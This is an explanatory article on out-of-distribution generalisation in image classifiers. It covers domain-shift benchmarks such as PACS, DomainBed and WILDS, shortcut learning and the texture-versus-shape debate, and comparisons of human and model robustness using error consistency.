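# Out-of-distribution generalisation in vision models: mixture-of-experts architectures and redesigned losses compared

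## What is domain shift, and how is generalisation across it measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on inputs that differ in kind from its training data. In computer vision, the usual test case is an image classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "guitar". Modern classifiers do very well on new images from the same source as their training examples, but noticeably worse on images from elsewhere. A network trained on photographs of dogs will often mislabel a pencil sketch of one, even though a person would recognise it at once.

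Researchers pursue two main remedies. One redesigns the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to steer the network towards features that stay useful when the source of the images changes. The other changes the architecture, as in a mixture of experts (MoE). An MoE contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router, a small learned function that sets how much each expert contributes to the output for a given image or part of an image. Most of the evidence on both remedies comes from a handful of datasets and one scoring procedure, and the details of that procedure matter a good deal.

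### Domains, shifts and neighbouring problems

A domain is a source or style of images with its own statistics, such as photographs, sketches, the tissue slides of one hospital, or the pictures from one fixed camera. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y, which describes how often each pairing of image and label occurs. Domain shift is a difference between the distributions of the training and test images.

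Any part of P(X, Y) can change between domains. The look of the images may change while their meaning stays the same, as when photographs of elephants give way to drawings of elephants. Class frequencies may change, as when one wildlife camera photographs many coyotes and another hardly any. The link between a feature and the label may also change. Colored MNIST, an artificial set of coloured handwritten digits, isolates this last case. In two of its three domains a digit's colour mostly agrees with its label, and in the third the association reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) trained models on this dataset, among others, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every domain. A relation that holds in training but not in the test domain is a spurious correlation.

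A model is trained on source domains and then applied to an unseen target domain. Domain generalisation means training on the sources to do well on the target when no target data are available. According to Zhou and colleagues, Blanchard and colleagues first posed the problem in 2011, for software that classifies the cells in patients' blood samples. Each patient is in effect a new domain, and retraining the software for every patient is impractical. Most work since then assumes several source domains, because features that are stable across them may also be stable in the target, but single-source generalisation uses only one.

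Domain generalisation is easily confused with two related problems, domain adaptation and OOD detection. In domain adaptation, the model receives images from the target domain during training, usually without labels, and can adjust to them. This makes the task easier, and a result in one setting is weak evidence about the other. In OOD detection, the system only has to flag an input as unfamiliar, whereas in domain generalisation it has to name the object correctly. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, which is why Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) score the two separately in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*

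### Ordinary training as a formula

The baseline for every remedy is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is simply ordinary training. It pools the images of all source domains and looks for the predictor f with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of source images, x_i is the i-th image, y_i is its correct label, and ℓ is a loss that measures how wrong the prediction is. For classifiers, ℓ is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.1 gives about 2.3, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Training lowers the average loss by changing the network's weights in many small steps.

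The formula does not refer to domains, so a feature that predicts the label in the source images lowers the sum even if it predicts nothing in the target. Many redesigned losses keep this sum and add a second term, multiplied by a weight λ, that penalises some kind of disagreement between the source domains. When λ is zero, these losses reduce to ERM.

Pooling also has a side effect: large domains count for more. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, write the objective differently, averaging first within each of the S source domains and then across them:

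$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{d=1}^{S}\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\ell\big(f(x_j^{(d)}),\,y_j^{(d)}\big)$$

where N_d is the number of images in domain d. The difference is not trivial. Their dataset PACS holds 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, by the count in *Fuse and Attend* (2022). If cartoons are the target, sketches make up 51 per cent of the pooled training images and photographs 22 per cent, while the second formula gives each source a third.

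### Two kinds of backbone

A classifier has a backbone, which turns the image into features (a long list of numbers), and a small final layer, which turns the features into a label. Two backbone designs are common in this field.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds strongly wherever the local pixels match its pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Later layers combine these responses over increasingly large areas. ResNet-50 is the usual example.

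A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. In every layer, an attention step lets each patch take in information from all the others, in proportions that depend on their content, so distant parts of an object can interact from the first layer on. A feed-forward network then processes each patch separately. In mixture-of-experts models, the experts usually replace this network. The small version, ViT-S/16, has 21.8 million trainable parameters, and ResNet-50 has 25.6 million. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) give these figures in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners* to show that the two models are similar enough in size for a fair comparison.

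Researchers usually pretrain a backbone by first training it on a large general dataset, often ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then fine-tune it by training it further on the source domains of the task.

### The five standard datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a public code base that runs many training methods on the same datasets under the same rules. Its first release had seven datasets, of which two are variants of the MNIST handwritten digits and five contain natural images or drawings. The table gives the sizes of DomainBed's versions of these five, and its last column gives the accuracy of uniform random guessing.

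| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | 14.3% |
| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | 20.0% |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 65 | 15,588 | 1.5% |
| TerraIncognita | camera locations L100, L38, L43, L46 | 10 | 24,788 | 10.0% |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | 0.3% |

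VLCS has the mildest shift in appearance. Its four domains are all photo collections, but their makers gathered them differently, so some have more city scenes, others more countryside, and some more side views of objects. Li and colleagues built PACS because they thought such photo-only tests were too easy. Its seven classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person, and its domains lie much further apart in a pretrained network's features than those of VLCS. They also argued, on practical grounds, that some kinds of picture are too scarce for anyone to collect a proper training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt this, at least for cartoons, and point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a small set of them.

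OfficeHome, introduced in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), covers everyday objects. The paper describes the product domain as objects without a background, like the pictures in an online shop, and the real domain as photos taken with a regular camera. DomainNet is far larger and covers a wider range of styles. To build it, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, searched the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting" and paid 20 annotators to remove images that didn't fit, which took about 2,500 hours. Its quickdraw domain consists of 500 doodles per class from an online drawing game.

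TerraIncognita differs from the other datasets because its shift arises in actual use. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses images from the American Southwest taken by camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and each location is a domain. The animals are often small, blurred or half hidden behind a bush. The original dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations, and DomainBed uses four of those locations.

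### The DomainBed protocol

For one training method and one dataset, the protocol runs as follows.

1. Shuffle the images of each domain and split them into a large part (80 per cent) and a small part (20 per cent).
2. Set one domain aside as the target. The rest are the sources.
3. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the weight λ of any extra loss term. With each combination, fine-tune an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the large parts of the source domains, using random crops, flips and colour changes.
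4. Measure the accuracy of all 20 models on the small parts of the source domains, pooled together, and keep the best model.
5. Measure that model's accuracy on the large part of the target domain.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with every other domain as the target, and average the results.
7. Repeat the whole procedure three times with fresh splits, settings and random seeds, and report the mean with its standard error.

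Testing one method on PACS therefore takes 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 training runs. The full study, with fourteen methods and three ways of choosing settings, took 58,000 runs and became known for the finding that well-tuned ERM is hard to beat. Dong and colleagues still use this scheme, holding out one domain at a time and choosing settings on source images, but with half as many random draws.

Step 4 is called training-domain validation. It assumes that the settings that work best on familiar domains also work best on an unfamiliar one, which may not hold. Leave-one-domain-out validation instead holds back each source domain in turn, trains on the rest, picks the settings with the best average performance on the held-back domains, and retrains on all the source domains. (Steps 2 and 6 are often called "leave-one-domain-out" too, but there the held-out domain is used for the final score, not to choose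 settings.) A third criterion, the oracle, picks the settings that do best on images from the target domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the oracle for comparison and say that it is not a valid way to benchmark. Domain generalisation assumes that no target data exist at training time, and choosing among 20 models by their target accuracy is a small amount of training on the target. Taken far enough, it would amount to ordinary supervised learning on the target. Using the same images to choose a model and to score it also inflates the score. Suppose 20 models are equally good and each measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point (a "point" from here on). The highest-scoring model will then look nearly two points better than it is. DomainBed's oracle chooses on the small part of the target and scores on the large part, which removes most of this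 inflation, but the choice still uses target data. It also considers only the final state of each model, so nobody can stop training when target accuracy happens to peak.

Even when researchers follow this procedure honestly, they repeat steps 3 and 4 from scratch for each target. The four PACS accuracies may therefore come from four different sets of settings, even though someone deploying a classifier would have to commit to one set.

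### A worked example

Suppose a method, tested on PACS, gets these OOD accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Sources | Target | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cartoons, photos, sketches | art | 82 | 88 |
| art, photos, sketches | cartoons | 78 | 78 |
| art, cartoons, sketches | photos | 96 | 96 |
| art, cartoons, photos | sketches | 74 | 72 |
| | **Average** | **82.5** | **83.5** |

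Method A's average score is (82 + 78 + 96 + 74) / 4 = 82.5, with each domain counting equally regardless of size. Weighting by the number of images would lower this to 80.3, because sketches are both the largest domain and the hardest. Method B's average is one point higher, entirely because of its score on paintings. It scores two points lower on sketches, so Method A would rank first on worst-domain score.

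Researchers then repeat the full experiment. If three runs of method A average 82.5, 81.9 and 83.4, the results table lists it as 82.6 ± 0.4 (mean ± standard error), and a method scoring 83.0 is not clearly better.

The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Suppose sketches are the target, and one combination of settings reaches 96.5 per cent accuracy on the source validation images and 74 per cent on sketches, while another reaches 96.0 and 77. Training-domain validation would select the first, giving a reported score of 74, whereas the oracle would select the second, giving 77. If a paper used the oracle for its own method and source images for the baseline without disclosing this, it would show a three-point gain on sketches that came entirely from how the settings were chosen.

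### Shifts from the field, and the ImageNet variants

Paintings and doodles are convenient for experiments, but few deployed systems will ever meet them. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets whose shifts arise in real applications, and not all of them consist of images. Their reason was that robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to another. Three of the image sets give the flavour:

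- iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps and 182 species as labels. The test cameras are new. The score gives rare species as much weight as common ones.
- Camelyon17 has 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to say whether a patch contains tumour, in slides from a hospital outside the training set, where the staining may look different.
- FMoW has satellite images with 62 types of building or land use. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.

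FMoW combines domain generalisation over time with what Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift, in which every test domain also appears in training but in different proportions. They included a dataset in WILDS only if performance dropped substantially under its shift. WILDS is therefore useful for testing remedies but unreliable for estimating how often real shifts do harm.

A last group of tests uses a classifier trained on ImageNet and changes only the test images. ImageNet is the single source domain, and the classifier usually gets no further training.

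ImageNet-C applies artificial damage to ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) designed it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to measure robustness to common corruptions, rather than to changes an attacker has tuned to fool the network. The corruptions fall into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) and come in graded severities.

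ImageNet-R tests a change of style, with 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. These differ from the training data because the original ImageNet annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). ImageNet-R leaves out most of the 1,000 classes partly to keep the labels reliable, since similar breeds such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers are hard to tell apart in a cartoon, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). ImageNet-Sketch contains only drawings but covers every class, with more than 50,000 images according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).

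ImageNet-A and ObjectNet consist of photographs. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so it tests hard natural cases but is biased against that network. ObjectNet shows household objects in odd orientations, from unusual viewpoints and in unexpected rooms, such as a chair on its side in a bathroom.

All these tests assume that the target domain is new to the model. When the target is sketches, that assumption is mostly safe for a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, but it may not hold for one pretrained on images from the whole web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* raises this concern.

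## Why do vision networks fail on images from a new domain?

Many rules can fit the same training images, and ordinary training provides no way to tell which of them will hold in another domain. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace a wide range of failures to shortcut learning, which is networks' tendency to learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that works on new images from the same source as the training images but fails when the source changes.

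### How a shortcut wins

In one toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these pictures correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the objects could appear anywhere. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the intended rule.

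Real datasets contain similar correlations. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow". One pneumonia classifier worked on X-rays from familiar hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. More images of the same kind rarely help, because they usually contain the same correlation.

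The easy rule wins partly because the usual training algorithm favours simple functions, and partly because the cross-entropy loss, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives to that class, so an image at p = 0.5 pushes on the weights with a strength of 0.5, and an image at p = 0.99 with a strength of 0.01. If grass lifts most cow pictures to p = 0.99 early in training, those pictures then hardly push the network towards using horns and legs. The few pictures of cows without grass still push it that way, but they count for little when the loss is averaged over all images.

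### Attributes and their frequencies

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe such failures in a general form. They treat an image x as the product of attributes a₁ to a_K, such as shape, colour or the hospital that took the scan. One of the attributes is the label. The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_K,\,x)=p(a_1,\dots,a_K)\;p(x\mid a_1,\dots,a_K)$$

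The first factor gives the frequency of each combination of attributes, and the second describes how images arise from a combination. Wiles and colleagues assume that only the first factor changes between training and test. A red ellipse looks the same in both places but may be common in one and rare in the other. They study three basic shifts:

- **Spurious correlation.** The label and another attribute go together in training but are independent at test.
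- **Low-data drift.** A value is rare in training and common at test. The training set might contain only a handful of red shapes.
- **Unseen data shift.** A value never occurs in training but does at test. At least two other values must occur in training, so that the network can learn that the attribute may vary while the label stays the same.

If the domain itself counts as an attribute, every test that holds out a domain involves an unseen data shift, usually mixed with the other two. In this case, the assumption about the second factor helps less than it seems to. The process that turns "elephant, sketch" into an image may well be fixed, but a network trained without sketches has no samples of it.

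Generalisation also depends on which attribute is the label. On a set of simple coloured shapes, Wiles and colleagues found that every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not every method did so to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. Presumably colour is easier to read from pixels, so a network trained to name shapes can use it as a shortcut.

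### The red ellipses, with counts

Li and colleagues, in their paper on mixtures of experts, illustrate the model with a task in which a classifier has to tell ellipses from squares. In training, 90 per cent of the ellipses are red and half of the squares are blue. At test, all combinations are equally common. With 100 ellipses and 100 squares in each set, a rule that looks only at colour (red means ellipse, blue means square) does as follows:

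| | Red ellipses | Blue ellipses | Red squares | Blue squares | Colour-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Test | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

At test the rule is no better than a coin toss, and it gets every blue ellipse and every red square wrong.

Li and colleagues expect the classifier to take colour as a shortcut. Judging by the counts, the effect is probably milder. The colour rule leaves 60 mistakes in training and a perfect shape rule leaves none, so a network that reads shape easily can reach a lower loss by using it. The colour shortcut does harm when shape is hard to make out. A network that reads the shape correctly in 80 per cent of images and falls back on colour in the rest would score 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 94 per cent in training and 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 90 per cent at test. A stronger spurious correlation would raise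 its accuracy on source images without improving it at test. If 90 per cent of the squares had been blue as well, the network would have scored 98 per cent in training and still 90 at test.

Li and colleagues call the imbalance a geometric skew. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, mentions the simple response of removing training images until the groups balance. Reweighting balances the groups without discarding any images. If each blue ellipse counts five times and each red one five-ninths of a time, both groups weigh 50, and the colour rule scores 50 per cent in training too. But someone has to know the colour of every training image, or at least guess which attribute is misleading.

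### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about which cues vision networks use is that they rely on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first found that silhouettes and edge drawings reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks (CNNs) far more than that of people. The unfamiliar style alone could have caused this, so they made images with more natural statistics in which shape and texture disagree. An algorithm repainted one picture with the surface pattern of another, giving, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images in 16 categories. Each participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

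Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 22.1 per cent. Three older networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent.

The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images reached a shape bias of 81 per cent. Its architecture was unchanged, so the texture bias can't be a fixed property of the design. Ordinary ImageNet may produce this bias because small patches of texture are often enough to identify the class. A network limited to windows of 9 by 9 pixels included the right label in its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images, against 10 per cent of the repainted ones.

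Later work has weakened the stronger claim that CNNs see texture instead of shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture filled the background as well as the object, and that it carried bits of contour and colour with it. They also note that the response icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds with an experiment in which masking out the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did.

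The ratio can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8 per cent shape accuracy and 2 per cent texture accuracy has the same shape bias as one with 80 per cent and 20 per cent, respectively. With all their labels allowed, ImageNet-trained CNNs predicted the shape label for only 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture label for 21 per cent.

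Burgert and colleagues suppress one visual cue at a time and measure how much accuracy the network keeps. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83 per cent when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid it kept only 28 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for people. A network that just counted surface patterns should have coped with the finer shuffle, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 depends on local shape, meaning contours and parts of objects. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62 per cent on the 6 by 6 test. However, shuffling adds false edges, and modern recipes may include augmentations that resemble the test.

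Kim and colleagues use separate images of pure shape and pure texture, and measure ResNet-50's texture preference at 0.49, against 0.77 on the old test. They picked ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten by texture, so the choice of classes may explain some of the near-even score. The claim that older ImageNet networks depend heavily on local cues seems well supported, but whether they generally prefer texture to shape depends a good deal on the test.

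The texture result of 2018 is a poor guide to which shortcuts current models take. CLIP, which learns by matching images from the web to their captions, has a shape bias of about 60 per cent on the original test. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model and answer in words, mostly fall between 53 and 74 per cent. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to seven conflicts, such as foreground against background and a pictured object against a word written over it. It found no common profile across models. Within the Qwen3.5 family alone, the preference for the object over the word ranged from 29.4 to 96.5 per cent.

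### Animals in front of a new background

The camera-trap photographs in TerraIncognita show the problem without any artificial images. Beery and colleagues open their paper by testing a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal.

In their main experiment they trained a classifier on ten camera locations and tested it both there, on different days, and at nine new locations. The species and the region were the same, and the overall mix of species was similar. The error rate rose from 19.1 to 41.0 per cent. When they cropped each image to the animal, it rose from 8.1 to 19.6 per cent, so the gap shrank from 22 points to about 11. Background clearly matters, but it can't be the whole story, since a large gap remains after most of it has gone.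 Lighting, camera type and pose differ too. (Cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame, which helps in its own right.)

At new locations, the network mainly struggled to name the animals, though it also missed more of them. A separate detector, which only had to find the animals, dropped from about 77 at the old locations to 71 at the new ones on a 100-point precision score. Extra training images from the old locations hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training images and 83.4 per cent with all of them.

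### Features the network has but does not use

A network can fail in a new domain even though it has learned the features it needs. To check for this, researchers replace the network's final layer and train only the new layer, using images in which the spurious correlation is weak or absent. If accuracy recovers, the old final layer was giving the useful features too little weight.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested networks on artificial images that combine an easy but unreliable cue with a harder, reliable one. Some networks had 0 per cent accuracy on the group of images they classified worst, even though a simple linear classifier could still read the reliable cue from their internal features. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) conjectures that this is common, and that ERM often learns features that are good enough for OOD use.

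A redesigned loss has the best chance of helping when the network has useful features it doesn't use, because the loss can penalise reliance on the shortcut, as the reweighted ellipses show. Group DRO, a loss that targets the worst-performing group instead of the overall average, seems to work this way. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), most of its gain comes from better weights in the last layer, and little from better features.

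Routing might help by keeping several features in use. Li and colleagues give the example of elephants, which a network can recognise on ImageNet by their grey skin alone. Many DomainNet elephants have no grey skin but keep the trunk and large ears. If one expert handles patches with trunks and another handles skin, the trunk feature may survive alongside the easier skin feature. This depends on the experts dividing the patches this way and on the final layer using their outputs.

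However, neither remedy can rely on the network having learned good features. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that when the reliable cue is noisier than the spurious one, ERM can leave a network with worse features than it had after pretraining. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that a later OOD loss can hardly recover a feature that ERM learned poorly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

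### Features that training never showed

Reweighting can't help when a group has no training examples, such as when the training set contains no blue ellipses. The network may still classify blue ellipses correctly, because it was trained on other blue objects and on ellipses of other colours. Generalisation is harder when the feature that indicates the label is missing from the training set.

Li and colleagues' theory assumes that the features of the training images cover those of the test images. They consider this realistic for DomainNet because images from a new domain can still have familiar features, as when a crude doodle of an elephant keeps the ears and trunk. If the test images have features missing from the training images, Li and colleagues consider generalisation impossible without strong restrictions on the function to be learned, because networks trained by gradient descent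 cannot approximate many nonlinear functions outside the range of their training data.

Every term in the ERM formula comes from a source image, so two networks with the same training loss can respond completely differently to features that no source image contains. A penalty for disagreement between source domains doesn't constrain those responses either, and a router has had no examples from which to learn where to send patches with such features. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute sharp drops in accuracy on camera-trap images from new regions to changed backgrounds and species absent from training, which can occur together. Whatever its loss or architecture, a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot name a species that isn't on the list.

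The remaining option is to get the missing features into training, for instance by pretraining on broader data. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tested the reverse by making CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained it until its features for DomainNet images resembled its features for random noise, while also training it on general images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy fell from 57.9 to 45.5 per cent on sketches, and from 12.1 to 0.3 per cent, the level of random guessing, on quickdraw doodles. Training on the general images alone gave 57.2 and 8.2 per cent, so most of the loss came from the forgetting. However, the forgetting also lowered ImageNet accuracy by about three points compared with training on the general images alone, and a network whose features have been scrambled may not behave like one that never learned them.

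## How far do machines trail people on unfamiliar images?

In laboratory comparisons from the late 2010s, people recognised distorted images far better than networks did. The best models now match or beat people on most of the distortions researchers have tested on both, although people still do better on strong blur and a few others. People and models still tend to get different images wrong, and this difference has shrunk less than the difference in accuracy.

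### Fair terms for the comparison

Human and model scores are comparable only if both come from the same images and the same list of possible answers. Several later studies build on the set-up used in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). Much as in the texture experiments, people see an image and then a noise pattern, and click on one of 16 everyday categories. The image appears for only 200 milliseconds because most image classifiers process a picture in a single pass, whereas a brain with more time can feed its first results back and refine them. The noise pattern also limits this feedback.

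ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, so the researchers convert their output to broader categories. They average the probabilities of all the classes within a category, such as all the dog breeds, and take the category with the highest average as the network's answer. Adding the probabilities instead would unfairly favour categories with many classes.

The short exposure limits how well people do, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that people might score higher with more time. A model that "exceeds people" in this kind of test does better than people who saw each image only briefly.

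The choice of images can also decide the result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses experiments in which researchers cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution, step by step, until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while the score of machine vision algorithms fell by only 0.14. But the researchers had selected the images at which people's recognition broke down, which made people look more sensitive than machines. When crops were selected by where a machine failed instead, the drop was fairly large for a network and small for people.

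### Error consistency

Two observers can both score 80 per cent and miss entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced error consistency, which measures how far two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, beyond the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and the mistakes are independent, the expected share of agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

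$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the observed share c_obs:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A κ of 1 means both observers miss exactly the same images, 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less than that.

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right. The agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If 12 of their 20 mistakes fall on the same images, both are right on 72 images and both wrong on 12, so the observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.84 and κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. With four shared mistakes κ is 0, and with none it is −0.25. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret a κ of 0.5 between equally accurate observers as the result of one copying the other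 on half of the images and answering independently on the rest.

Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. Suppose the model improves to 95 right answers out of 100 while the person stays at 80. Even if the person also missed all five images that the model gets wrong, the two would agree on only 85. The agreement expected by chance is 0.77, so κ can't exceed 0.35. A model can therefore look less human simply because it has become more accurate than people.

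κ is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 images the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and models in the 2021 data. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, but few experiments with people use that many. κ also does not take into account which wrong answers the observers gave. If both misclassify a dog, they count as agreeing even if one answers "cat" and the other "chair".

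In an early study, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings and on images with conflicting shape and texture, κ between networks and people was close to zero. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another.

### The 2021 comparison

The 2021 study was much broader. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered images, and the researchers tested 52 models on the same images. Five sets changed the style of the image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted like paintings, and the shape-texture conflicts. The other twelve applied changes such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation, most of them at several strengths. Four to ten people took part for each set.

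ResNet-50 averaged 55.9 per cent accuracy over all 17 sets. A large vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images averaged 73.3 per cent, above the human average. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, was the most accurate model, averaging 82.9 per cent.

The average hides a split. Models exceeded people on twelve sets, but people were more robust on sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, conflict images and blur. In all five of these the fine texture is missing or misleading, which fits the reliance of older networks on local cues. (On the conflict images the correct answer is by definition the shape, so a network that goes by texture scores badly.)

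Higher accuracy often came without higher error consistency (κ) with people. CLIP had the highest average κ, at 0.281. Noisy Student was far more accurate than the plain ResNet-50 but had a lower κ, at 0.169 compared with 0.208. On the five datasets where people outperformed the models, more accurate models almost always made more human-like errors, but this pattern did not hold on the other twelve. The limit on κ may explain part of this, because the highest possible κ falls as a model's accuracy rises above that of people.

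Klein and colleagues later added confidence intervals to these results. People agree with one another more than any model agrees with them, but each model's interval overlaps those of its neighbours in the ranking, so small differences between models mean little. They also point out that two people usually have similar accuracies, which makes a high κ between them easier to reach. Differences in accuracy therefore explain some of the apparent gap in strategy between people and models.

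The models made very similar mistakes. On sketches, κ was 0.67 between ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S, despite their different designs. It was 0.44 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on the repainted version. On sketches, therefore, changing the training images altered the errors more than changing the architecture did, though on silhouettes the two values were almost the same (0.68 and 0.67).

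### Distortions that are rare on the web

Some of the winning models of 2021 had trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which include plenty of blur, noise and compression damage. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that should hardly occur even in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images. Each was applied at five strengths to ImageNet photographs in 16 categories.

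Nineteen students classified 11,400 of these images in total. Each image stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the 2021 experiments, and high scores earned a cash bonus. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. Its "best vision model" column shows the highest score among 16 image classifiers, so different rows may refer to different models.

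| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes redraw the image | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitch: strips and colour channels shift sideways | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
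| Luminance checkerboard: brightness jumps from cell to cell | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
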